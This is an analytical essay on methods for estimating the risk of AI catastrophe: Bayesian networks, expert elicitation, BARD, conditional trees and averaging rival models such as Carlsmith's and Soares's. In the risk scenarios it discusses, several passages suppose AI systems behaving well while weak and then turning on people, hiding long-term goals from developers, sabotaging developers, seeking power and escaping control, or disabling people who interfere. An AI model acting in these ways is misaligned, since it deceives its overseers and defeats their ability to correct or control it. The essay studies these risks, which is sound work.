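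The modellers knew they had left out some routes. Bayesian networks often include a "leak", which is the probability that the outcome happens in some way the model does not show, but the modellers set it to zero for simplicity. A leak acts like one more independent route under an OR gate, so it is the easiest structural question to ask an expert. But the answers would probably be too low, as the allowances for other causes were in the car experiment.

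The team kept the steps fairly broad because two experts may imagine different ways of carrying out a very narrow step, and multiplying their answers can then describe an attack that nobody has in mind. The team also says its method may not suit diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. This seems to exclude gradual disempowerment.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI system creates intolerable cyber risk. They treat choosing the nodes and arrows as a separate task, which modellers can base on data, expert elicitation or both. Their example is phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money. One node is the increase in phishing caused by AI, which might depend on how easily attackers can get suitable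 AI tools and how well existing filters work. Jackson and colleagues chose these illustrative nodes themselves, based on published research.

Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to test the structure, and say that asking experts whether they broadly agree with a model is not enough. They would ask whether an important variable is missing, whether the arrows match established accounts of how attacks unfold, and whether the model would have predicted recent incidents from the data available beforehand. The last test is a particular problem for catastrophe models, because there are no incidents to predict. Jackson and colleagues aim to combine experts' probabilities into a single distribution that represents the group. Two experts who wanted different arrows would still have to share a network.

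### A separate model for each expert

Climate researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when scientists disagreed about how the climate works as well as about particular numbers. Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists one at a time. They asked each scientist for probability distributions over the same quantities, such as how much the world would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. They did not supply a climate model to fill in, so each scientist could reason from whatever model, data or theory they trusted.

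This works because people with very different theories can still give a probability for the same measurable outcome. Morgan and Keith found a wide range of opinion. On most subjects other than the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, the scientists disagreed more than official consensus documents usually suggested. One scientist confidently expected far less warming than the others did. A group that had to agree on a model first might have left this view out of its result.

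Millner, Calel and colleagues, in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, note another advantage of interviewing experts. Experts can allow for flaws they know about in climate models, so their answers may reflect more of the uncertainty than the models do. But Millner and colleagues also question the interviews' assumption that probabilities can capture what an expert knows. Someone who can't choose between two theories of the climate may have no settled probability to report, and will give one anyway if the interviewer insists.

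Morgan and Keith's approach takes a lot of interviewing, and the numbers it produces leave out most of each expert's reasoning. If two scientists give different distributions, a reader can't tell from these alone whether they disagree about clouds or oceans.

Evans and colleagues (1994), in *Use of Probabilistic Expert Judgment in Uncertainty Analysis of Carcinogenic Potency*, recorded more of the experts' reasoning. They wanted to describe the cancer risk from a given dose of a chemical as a probability distribution, because scientists disagreed about how to get from tests at high doses to the low doses people encounter. They used a probability tree for each expert, in which each fork is a scientific question, each branch is a possible answer with a probability, and each path ends in an estimate of the risk.

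Suppose, with invented numbers, that one toxicologist gives a 70% chance that a chemical causes cancer only at doses high enough to damage tissue, so that a low dose is harmless, and a 30% chance that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose, so that the low dose gives cancer to one person in 100,000. A second toxicologist gives these theories 50% and 20%, and gives a 30% chance to a third theory, under which the low dose gives cancer to one person in a million. Their average risks are close, at 3 and 2.3 in a million, but their trees show that the second toxicologist takes seriously a theory the first has not considered. The trees also show that an experiment on tissue damage would matter a great deal to both.

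In a pilot project on formaldehyde, researchers interviewed eight specialists in how the body absorbs and processes chemicals, and found their opinions polarised. Risk assessors could respond by presenting several estimates that the experts found biologically plausible. The researchers also thought that the experts would probably converge if a few specific studies went well, but no one can make that prediction about experts on AI catastrophe.

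In an AI version of these trees, Soares could begin with whether any actor can prevent the deployment of a dangerous system, and Garfinkel could begin with whether AI will consist of single planners or loose networks. Both trees could end in the same outcome, such as the loss of human control by 2070. But an interviewer would have to build each tree with the expert and check that both experts meant the same thing by that outcome.

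### Building one network as a group

Intelligence analysts also have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and the US government funded a system to help them do this with Bayesian networks. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, whose name stands for Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi. In a Delphi process, experts answer a question privately and anonymously, see the others' answers, and then answer again. BARD applies this process to every part of a network, including which variables it contains and how arrows connect them.

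The work has six steps. Group members list the hypotheses and the evidence, choose the variables, draw the arrows, enter the probabilities, try out the network on particular cases, and write a report. At each step, members must make their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. They can then discuss the differences under pseudonyms, copy parts of one another's work, and go back to change an earlier step. A facilitator merges the results into a group version and has the final say if members can't agree.

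One of BARD's training problems shows how much a single arrow can change the answer. A swimmer tests positive for a banned drug. Only 1% of swimmers take such drugs, and the test gives a false positive 2% of the time. The chance that she cheated is about 32% after one positive sample and 96% after a second. Then her doctor confirms that she takes a permitted medicine that can also trigger the test. In a network with an arrow from the medicine to the test result, the chance falls to 49%. Someone whose network lacked that arrow would stay at 96%, however carefully they had estimated the other probabilities.

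Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the system over five weeks. They randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 BARD teams or to work alone with Google's office software and, if they wished, pen-and-paper methods for probability. Outside raters marked everyone's reports on three reasoning problems. The BARD teams did better on all three, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the control group's scores, a very large effect. Because the experiment compared teams with individuals, it can't separate the effect of the networks from the effect of working together. In an earlier experiment, members of the same project found that even a little Delphi-style interaction improved the structures people drew.

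The problems had correct answers, and the instructions stated the probabilities that people needed. That let the raters mark the reports, but the experiment provides little evidence about a subject where people dispute every probability. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, because it works out what follows from people's beliefs whether or not the beliefs are true. An AI expert using BARD could expect help in being consistent, but nobody has tested whether the group's network would come any closer to the truth.

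BARD is less demanding than most software for Bayesian networks, but using it still takes considerable effort. The full training takes about four hours. Korb and colleagues paid their participants, and 145 of the 198 people who started in the BARD teams took part in all five weeks, as did 23 of the 44 who started alone. The government agency that funded BARD ran its own trial of four such systems with volunteers who received little compensation. So many dropped out that the agency stopped the trial early without any usable data.

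In a dispute like the one about AI, merging the members' networks also has a drawback. The group's network settles each disagreement about an arrow, so a reader can't tell that members disagreed. A modeller who wanted to study the disagreement would do better to keep each member's own network. BARD makes these easy to collect, because members have to draw them before they see anyone else's.

### Attempts with AI experts

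The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project began at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and continued with volunteers and grants. Its members drew a large map of the hypotheses in the debate about AI risk and planned to turn it into a model that experts could fill in. They based the map on published arguments, their own understanding and comments from other researchers, and they told readers that parts of it were already wrong.

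The members wanted to separate fundamental disagreements from differences over quantities. Their example of a difference over quantities is one person who is 50% confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 and another who is 90% confident that it won't arrive before 2050. Their example of a fundamental disagreement is between the views that AI will be aligned by default, that at least some possible AI systems are misaligned, and that hardly any possible AI systems are aligned. They don't mention that the first view is about what developers will produce and the other two are about all the systems that could exist, so someone could hold the first and the third together. Experts asked for a probability of "alignment" would therefore be answering different questions.

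The project therefore planned to start with a qualitative card-sorting task, which it adapted from anthropology. The interviewer gives an expert cards with AI safety terms on them and asks the expert to group them in any way that seems useful. Experts can add cards for missing ideas and put copies of one card in several groups. They talk as they sort, and the interviewer asks why certain cards belong together, how the groups are related and whether other people would agree. The task produces an arrangement of cards and a set of notes, with no probabilities.

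The team did this first because experts often can't answer a question phrased in someone else's terms. Their example was whether "mesa-optimizers", AI systems that acquire goals of their own during training, will emerge. Researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers, and people who aren't already worried about the problem may not be able to answer usefully, so an average of the answers would mostly reflect the views of people who are worried.

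When the team described the card-sorting task, they had tried it only among themselves and had no good way of summarising the results except through long discussion. The task is a reasonable proposal for finding structural disagreements, but it has not produced evidence about how common these are among AI experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to build what it calls conditional trees. Each expert names an event that would change their estimate of the final risk if it happened by a certain date. They then imagine that it has happened, or that it hasn't, and look for the next event that would matter.

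An expert who puts the risk at 10% might say there is a 20% chance of an AI system sabotaging its developers by 2030. They would raise their risk estimate to 30% if it did and lower it to 5% if it didn't, which gives a weighted average of 10%. Their next question might be whether governments restrict AI development if the sabotage happened, or whether companies let AI run their research if it didn't. Carlsmith's chain has no place for the question that follows a no.

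The interviews produced 75 questions. To find out which were useful, the institute asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, those from the trees were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on public forecasting sites. This does not show that the trees are complete. Superforecasters' views of AI risk also differ from those of many AI experts, so a question that would be decisive for Soares could score badly with them.

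Software might replace the interviews. Meyer's AMTAIR, short for Automating the Modelling of Transformative AI Risks, uses a language model to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network. It first extracts the claims and the links between them, and then adds the probabilities, so a person can check the structure before any numbers go in. Carlsmith's report is one of its test cases.

AMTAIR can recover only what a writer has written, or what a language model infers from it. Carlsmith's six credences are too few for a full network of his premises, so someone has to supply the rest. Soares's list of what must go right has no numbers. The method would probably be most useful for producing first drafts of networks that the writers could then correct. A pessimist would surely object more precisely to a wrong arrow in a network of their own argument than to a form based on someone else's argument.

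### Time, comparison and missing dynamics

Asking for the structure adds to a task that experts already find too long. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no event that depends on six others needs 64 probabilities, one for each combination of their outcomes. An expert who can add arrows will soon draw a network they don't have time to fill in. The people who know most about AI are also among the busiest, and the cyber team could recruit only about a fifth of the experts it approached, even for a task with a fixed structure.

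There is still a case for spending some of the experts' time on structure. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, structural choices are hard to revisit. A wrong probability is quick to replace, but adding a step between two others means going back to every expert, because the later estimates were conditional on the old steps. A modeller could ask for the structure first and then for only a few numbers.

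Networks drawn by different experts are also hard to compare, which is one reason the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raised the question of how to combine several models. Even if everyone accepted Carlsmith's six premises as the nodes and allowed arrows only from earlier premises to later ones, there would be 15 possible arrows and 32,768 possible networks. If arrows could run in either direction without forming loops, there would be 3,781,503 networks. Many of these would express the same beliefs, but a modeller could not average two of them node by node, because their probabilities are conditional on different things.

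Merging experts' arrows can produce an invalid network. One expert may think that competition between companies leads to careless safety work, and another that careless work by one company forces the others to compete. Each can draw a valid network, but combining their arrows creates a loop, which an ordinary Bayesian network does not allow. The modeller could split each event by period, as with Carlsmith's feedback from early failures, but this would again require extra probabilities.

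Experts' answers can be compared wherever their networks share an event with the same definition. The networks should share at least the final outcome and its deadline, which is why Morgan and Keith could compare scientists with different theories. The conditional trees allow a little more comparison, because people can forecast questions from someone else's tree. If two experts filled in each other's networks, each would learn which events they had left out of their own and which of the other's events they thought irrelevant.

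In *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024), Vojtech Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson raise a more basic doubt about whether any manageable model could contain what matters. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal, if pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model would have to include before its results could count for or against particular arguments for the hypothesis.

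Each argument can be tested only in a model with particular features. One argument is that an AI system would use up resources that people need to stay alive. Testing it requires a model that contains resources of this kind, within reach of the system's actions. Another argument is that the system would disable people to stop them from interfering, which requires a model in which people can notice the system and try to stop it. A simple simulated world in which neither can happen will never produce an extinction, whatever goal the system has, so its safe results are not evidence about the real world. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson think each of their conditions makes a model considerably more complicated. A model that met all of them might be too complicated for anyone to analyse, in which case current scientific methods could not detect the danger even if it were real.

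This argument applies to models that calculate what an AI system would do. An expert-filled model avoids the difficulty by asking someone for the probability. Carlsmith's premise 5 covers the whole struggle between people and power-seeking systems with one number, so the expert weighs the resources, the interference and the response without the model representing them. That makes the model easy to complete, but its structure does not test the arguments about how the struggle would go.

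The conditions are still useful when experts draw their own networks. For each argument an expert gives, the modeller can check whether the network includes the events it depends on. If an expert says that AI systems will compete with people for energy, but nothing in their network concerns energy, either the network is incomplete or the argument did not affect their estimate. The modeller can ask the expert which is the case.

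## Weighting rival models

Experts who draw their own models will usually end up with different probabilities of catastrophe. A policymaker who needs one figure can combine them by model averaging, which weights each model's answer by how credible the model is:

P(C) = Σ P(C | model k) × weight k

To find the overall probability of catastrophe, P(C), multiply each model's weight by P(C | model k), the probability of catastrophe if model k is right, and add up the results. Each weight is the probability that the model is right, so the weights must total 1. This formula follows from the rules of probability if exactly one of the models is right.

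Carlsmith's model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. Soares put his own numbers into the shorter version of Carlsmith's argument and got 77%. A reader who gives Carlsmith's model a weight of 80% and Soares's 20% gets an average of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.77, or 19.4%. Soares's model contributes 15.4 of those 19.4 points, although the reader finds it much less credible. Moving another 10 points of weight to it would raise the average by 7.2 points, more than Carlsmith's whole estimate.

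Averaging rival models can turn a structural disagreement into a parametric one. Two people who reject each other's models can both accept the averaging formula but give the models different weights, including zero. They then need a way to choose the weights.

### What could change the weights

Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change the weights:

new weight k = weight k × P(D | model k) / Σ [weight j × P(D | model j)]

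D is the new evidence, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the models so that the new weights total 1. A model gains weight if it gave the evidence a higher probability than the models did on average.

So far the main evidence is that no AI catastrophe has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carlsmith's model implied a 0.1% chance of one by now and Soares's a 1% chance. The chances of seeing no catastrophe were then 99.9% and 99%, and the weights move from 80:20 to 80.1:19.9. The shift is small because both models put nearly all of the danger in the future, when AI systems will be more capable. Survival until 2070 would be much stronger evidence, cutting the weight on Soares's model from 20% to about 6%, but it would come too late to improve the forecast.

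Survival may be even weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because nobody would be alive to observe an extinction. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis for a particle accelerator, which argued that artificial collisions wouldn't destroy the Earth because natural ones never had. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that any observers would find their own planet intact, however many others had been destroyed.

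The weights can move sooner if the models also predict nearer events. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Carlsmith's model gives a 20% chance that by 2030 researchers find a widely used AI system hiding long-term goals from its developers, and Soares's gives 60%. Finding such a system would raise the weight on Soares's model from 20% to 43%, and not finding one would lower it to 11%. If the two estimates of catastrophe stayed at 5% and 77%, the weighted average would be 36% in the first case and 13% in the second. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any estimate of a rare disaster. If the model also implies a rate for smaller, more common disasters, people can compare that rate with the record.

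Carlsmith's model is hard to check in this way. The closest it comes to a smaller disaster is an event causing $1 trillion of damage, and the only date he gives for it is the 2070 deadline. An alarming incident would not necessarily favour the more pessimistic model. A serious AI accident followed by strict new laws would fit Carlsmith's account better than Soares's. Several quiet years would not greatly surprise Soares, because he expects few early failures.

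### Probabilities or log odds

A modeller could average the log odds of the two estimates instead of the probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| | Carlsmith's model | Soares's model | Average, weighted 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 77% | 19.4% |
| Odds | 0.053 | 3.35 | |
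| Log odds | −2.94 | 1.21 | −2.11 |
| Log odds turned back into a probability | 5% | 77% | 10.8% |

With the same models and weights, averaging the probabilities gives 19.4% and averaging the log odds gives 10.8%. Averaging the probabilities is the right method for rival models. If Carlsmith's model is correct in 80 of 100 worlds that look like ours and Soares's is correct in the other 20, catastrophe happens in 4 of the 80 and about 15 of the 20. That is about 19 of the 100 worlds, which agrees with 19.4% and not 10.8%.

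*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a listener who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds, which the post calls a popular answer, gives about 3.2%. Many forecasters prefer log odds for pooling people's opinions. That can make sense when each person has some of the evidence about one question and nobody's estimate is the correct one, but less so when the estimates come from incompatible accounts of the world.

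Averaging log odds also gives a lot of influence to whichever model is most confident. If a model at 10% and a model at one in a billion have equal weights, the average probability is 5%, but averaging the log odds gives about 0.001%. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that the risk is 10% ends up with an estimate about 10,000 times lower than 10%.

### Bostrom and Goertzel

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) averages the views of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has criticised it. The paper uses a fault tree from *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), in which an AND gate joins six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to occur. Superintelligence, meaning AI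 far more capable than people, must be possible. Someone must build an AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, and people must fail both to contain it and to give it safe goals. The AI must also not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from causing a catastrophe.

Baum and colleagues set three of the conditions to 100% because the two men's dispute did not concern them. On the other three, they read the disagreement as follows:

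- Containment: Bostrom thinks an AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong. Goertzel thinks an AI less clever than people would give itself away first, because keeping up a web of lies is difficult.
- Safe goals from people: Bostrom thinks it is much easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human values. Goertzel thinks human values are harder to learn than most things, but not extraordinarily hard.
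- Safe goals from the AI itself: Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it already has. Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on shared values such as joy, growth and choice, though he grants that people today might find the results abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and then chose a weight for each dispute separately.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom's view |
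|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI does not develop safe goals itself | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 51% | 10% | |

Neither man supplied these numbers, although Goertzel commented on a draft of the paper. The chance of catastrophe is about 25% with the weights in the table and 26% with equal weights on every dispute.

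Averaging the two complete models, 51% and 10%, gives about 31%. Averaging each condition separately gives a lower figure because it includes combinations of views that neither Bostrom nor Goertzel holds. Three disputes with two sides each have eight possible combinations, and equal weights make all eight equally likely. Two are Bostrom's and Goertzel's actual positions. The other six, such as Bostrom's view on containment with Goertzel's on everything else, average about 24%, which lowers the overall average. Froolow's simulation mixed his respondents' answers in the same way, with the same effect.

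The right way to average depends on how the three disputes are related, so neither 26% nor 31% is correct in general. Averaging the complete models assumes that one of the two men is right about everything, which would be reasonable if a single underlying fact, such as how alien AI minds are, decided all three disputes. Averaging each condition separately assumes that being right about deception has no bearing on being right about values. Baum and colleagues had reason to treat the disputes separately because they sided with Goertzel on the first two and Bostrom on the third. That combination of views gives a 19% risk, and their weights imply a 57% chance that it is correct, compared with only a 9% chance that either man is right on all three. Their 25% estimate therefore mostly reflects combinations of views that neither man holds.

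Some of the weights have little effect on the total. Baum and colleagues favoured Goertzel on containment partly because AI systems in 2017 were far from able to outwit people by lying. Later systems have shown some deceptive behaviour, which is a reason to give Bostrom's view more weight. But raising that weight from 10% to 50% only moves the total from 25% to 27%, because the two views' estimates for containment differ by only 10 percentage points.

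Baum and colleagues warn that both experts could be wrong, or that the truth could be some blend of their positions and others. They say that allowing for other positions could move the probability to almost any value between 0 and 1. They also set three conditions to 100% without justification, and thought 25% was probably too high, potentially by several orders of magnitude. Because every version of the calculation uses the same AND gate, the averaging covers only parametric disagreement. Changing the weights cannot represent the view that a catastrophe could happen without self-improving AI.

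### Inside and outside views

An average can include estimates that are not broken into steps, as it can in Martin, Chrisman and Englander's interactive version of Carlsmith's model. They treat his premises as an inside view, which splits the question into causes. An outside view compares AI catastrophe with a class of similar cases, such as past predictions of disaster or new species that displaced old ones. Users rate how strongly the outside arguments support catastrophe, from 0 for no risk to 1 for certainty, and then choose how much weight to give Carlsmith's model relative to them. A weight of 3 makes it count three times as much. Users can also weight individual reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

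With Carlsmith's 5% and an outside estimate of 1%, a 3:1 weighting gives 4% and equal weights give 3%. Someone who bases the outside estimate on the species that humans drove to extinction might set it at 30%, which gives 11% or 17.5% with the same weights. The choice of comparison therefore matters more than the choice of weight. Martin, Chrisman and Englander discuss comparisons that support different estimates. Past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, which is a reason for a low estimate, but unusual events are more plausible if technology really is changing the world faster now than at almost any time in history.

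Participants in the 2023 workshop on the interactive model wanted the outside views to have more than their default weight, and suggested equal weights. A comparison with past predictions and a chain of causes are two kinds of evidence about one future, so both could be sound. The weights are therefore not probabilities that a model is right, and the law of total probability, which justifies averaging rival models, does not apply. The weighted result is a compromise between two judgements.

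Martin, Chrisman and Englander also thought modellers should be uncertain whether to treat survival or catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen. They suggested comparing a model of each kind in detail, but their own version contains only Carlsmith's model.

### Earthquakes and weather

Earthquake specialists have much more experience of weighting rival models. OpenQuake's *Logic trees* traces the method to a 1984 proposal by Kulkarni and colleagues and calls it an essential part of current hazard models. A logic tree works like the trees that Evans and colleagues drew for cancer risk. One fork might cover how often faults in a region produce large earthquakes. Each branch has a weight, and each path through the tree is a complete model of the hazard at a site.

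For example, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva use a tree for the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis). The tree combines five models of how often earthquakes occur with three equations for how the ground shakes, giving 15 complete models. Each gives the probability that shaking at the site will exceed a given strength.

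To combine rival models with the averaging formula, the branches at each fork must cover every possibility without overlapping. Bommer and Scherbaum's *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* questions whether they do so in practice. Musson's *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment* (2012) answers that this is an obstacle only for someone who thinks a branch can be "true". Others in the field read a weight as the probability that a branch is the one to use. A modeller could read the weights on Carlsmith's and Soares's models the same way, as the chance that each is the better guide. That makes the weights easier to defend, but then the average is only as good as the better guide.

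Specialists also disagree about whether to report the average or the whole spread of results. Marzocchi and colleagues illustrate the choice with two boys and five biased coins. Tim's two coins land heads 30% and 40% of the time, and Tom's three land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, about 54% of the tosses will be heads. But if the same unknown coin is used every time, the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. They think earthquake hazard is like the second case, so the average is not the true hazard and people should report the distribution.

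This argument is weaker for AI catastrophe, which can happen only once. Before a single toss of an unknown coin, 54% is the right probability of heads. The spread still matters because a reader who sees both 5% and 77%, rather than only 19.4%, learns that there is a large dispute that research might settle.

*Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (2012) reports that the weights experts gave their equations for ground shaking affected the hazard less than the choice of equations did. For AI the weights matter a great deal, because the models' estimates are so far apart. A reader who gives 80% weight to a model that puts the risk at 5% and 20% to Soares's, which puts it at 77%, gets an average of 19.4%. Reversing the weights raises it to 62.6%. The choice of models matters too, since a reader who had never heard of Soares's model would have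 estimated 5%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that the field should expect to need several models. For example, deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold may require a different model from deciding which precautions work best. The paper also recommends ensembles, in which modellers compare or average the results of models with slightly different assumptions. If the models give similar answers, people can have more confidence in them. If they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter most.

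The paper cites weather forecasting as a success, because weighting models by their predictive skill gives well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unweighted ensemble. Forecasters can learn which models are skilful by comparing predictions with the actual weather every day. The paper acknowledges that nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, since waiting for the outcomes that would test a model defeats the purpose of having one. It suggests checking whether a model's result stays stable when its inputs change, and testing parts of the model separately. These checks can expose a flawed model, but they can't show whether Carlsmith or Soares should get more weight.

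### None of the models is right

A modeller can allow for an incomplete set of models by giving some weight to the possibility that all of them are wrong. Ord and colleagues give the formula for a single argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report might put the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

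One in 1,000 is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals, and they point out that a paper can be seriously flawed without being retracted. They divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics but left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, much as a model of AI catastrophe can leave out a route to catastrophe.

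When an argument is very probably sound, this correction matters only if the calculated risk is tiny, as it was for the skeptics at 0.013%. But few people would call a model of AI catastrophe very probably sound. Suppose a reader thinks Carlsmith's structure is as likely to be wrong as right. If they put the risk at 30% if the structure is wrong, their total estimate is about 18%, and if they put it at 1%, their total is about 3%. Carlsmith's six numbers contribute only about 2.6 points to either total.

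The reader has no model to supply that 30% or 1%. Ord and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in physics, saying we have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument failed. With AI, the modeller needs at least a rough estimate of the overall risk that doesn't come from any of the models. An expert could provide one before seeing the premises.

Adding a second argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first one's. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments: that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would keep their electric charge, and that even neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that still exist. The second and third arguments cover the possibility that the earlier ones fail. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance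 that both are wrong is 1%. If they rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could still be 10%.

### Models that share assumptions

The long and short versions of Carlsmith's model, Soares's answers to the short one, and the interactive model all assume that the danger comes from power-seeking systems that escape human control. If the danger comes from something else, they could all be wrong. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among models that different people built from different starting points.

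Related models can also have too much influence on the average. Suppose a modeller has three variants of Carlsmith's model, all at about 5%, and one of Soares's at 77%. Weighting all four equally gives 23%, but counting the three variants as one model gives 41%. Someone could therefore lower the average by publishing more variants of an optimistic model, or raise it by publishing more variants of a pessimistic one. Marzocchi and colleagues say that each model's weight should reflect both how much confidence it deserves and how strongly it correlates with the others.

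*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because each covers a selection of scenarios. Averaging any number of lower bounds still gives a lower bound. Averaging a lower bound with an upper bound, such as the one that comes from listing ways to survive, doesn't help much either, because the true risk could be anywhere between the two.

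### Disputed weights

Carlsmith and Soares would probably weight the models very differently, each for the same reasons he prefers his own. Someone who gives Soares's model a weight of 5% gets an average probability of catastrophe of 8.6%, while someone who gives it 80% gets 62.6%. Agreeing to average the models therefore leaves the disagreement almost as large as before.

The modeller could ask outsiders instead, or survey experts about how good each model is, but the weights would then depend on who is asked. The adversarial collaboration found that skeptics and concerned participants trusted different people, and a survey of alignment researchers would presumably produce different weights from a survey of superforecasters. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the modeller still decides which models to include and which to count as variants of another model.

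The weights are still useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two people agree that one model gives 5% and the other 77%, and disagree only about how to weight the models, arguing about individual premises won't bring them together. They can instead look for a nearer-term event that the two models predict differently.

### Different outcomes

The averaging formula requires C to mean the same event in every model. In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, an AI gaining the power to dominate the world is not a catastrophe unless something further happens, such as human extinction. They adopted this position for the sake of analysis and say that others could contest it. Carlsmith takes almost the opposite position in his premise 6, to which he assigns 95%, because he thinks permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe whatever the AI systems did next.

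The models' estimates also depend on different conditions. Baum and colleagues set the probability that someone builds a self-improving AI to 100%, so their 25% is conditional on that happening, and it has no deadline. Carlsmith's 5% accounts for the chance that nobody builds APS systems by 2070. If there were a 30% chance of a self-improving AI by then, the 25% would become about 7.5%. Averaging 25% with 5% would mix a conditional risk with an unconditional one.

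A modeller can repair some of these mismatches by asking each expert for the probability of one agreed outcome by one agreed date. Some experts might have to add a final step to their models, such as the probability that AI domination leads to extinction. This works when the models follow the same path but stop at different points. It won't help if the experts disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI rule is a catastrophe, since that isn't a question of probability.

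### Doing without the average

Modellers can report the results of rival models separately. Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, describes doing this with a large model of climate change and policy. He and his colleagues were so unsure about some of its equations that they ran it with many sets of structural assumptions. The probability that a particular carbon tax would do more good than harm ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, depending on the set.

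Another exercise used nine versions of the energy part of the model. The versions differed in whether companies find new oil and gas, whether fuel prices drive invention, whether clean technology gets cheaper as people gain experience with it, and whether rich countries share it with poor ones. The average cost of cutting emissions ranged from 0.05% to 0.48% of welfare. Delay was harmful on average in some versions and beneficial in others, a disagreement that a single average across the versions would have hidden.

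Morgan and his colleagues then stopped looking for the best policy and instead looked for one that worked reasonably well in all versions of the model. They programmed simulated policymakers to observe the model's climate, choose a strategy, and choose again a few years later. Strategies based on greenhouse gas concentrations seemed to do better than those based on emissions or temperature. Morgan warns that not every problem will have such a clearly better option.

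The same approach could work for AI if models that disagree about the size of the risk agree about what reduces it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Baum and colleagues' example shows how models can agree or disagree about an intervention. Strong confinement, such as cutting an AI off from the internet, makes it easier to contain but may also stop it from learning human values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that confinement lowers the chance that containment fails by 20 percentage points and raises the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals by 10. The risk falls from 51% to 38% on Bostrom's numbers and from 10% to 7.5% on Goertzel's, so confinement helps on both. If confinement lowers the chance of containment failure by only 8 points, the risk falls to 49% on Bostrom's numbers but rises to 10.5%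 on Goertzel's.

Models that agree a measure would reduce risk may still disagree about how much, which affects how much to spend on it. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk from 5% to 4% on one model and from 77% to 67% on another. The benefit is ten times as large on the second, so a government choosing between this programme and a vaccine programme needs to know which model is nearer the truth. The models may also agree because they all leave out the same harm. A measure that keeps advanced AI in a few hands might do well in every model of power-seeking AI but badly in one that included dictatorship.

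Casman, Morgan and Dowlatabadi (1999), in *Mixed Levels of Uncertainty in Complex Policy Models*, suggest simplifying a model as it moves beyond what people understand. A modeller might use detailed equations for the first few years, then estimates to the nearest power of ten, and finally only upper and lower bounds. The modeller decides when to switch, and can blend the models during each change using weights based on judgement. Casman and colleagues also propose reporting how the probability that the model has failed changes over time, and assigning separate probabilities to possible surprises. Morgan expects that experts could name only some of the surprises and assign probabilities to even fewer, but he thinks this is better than ignoring them.

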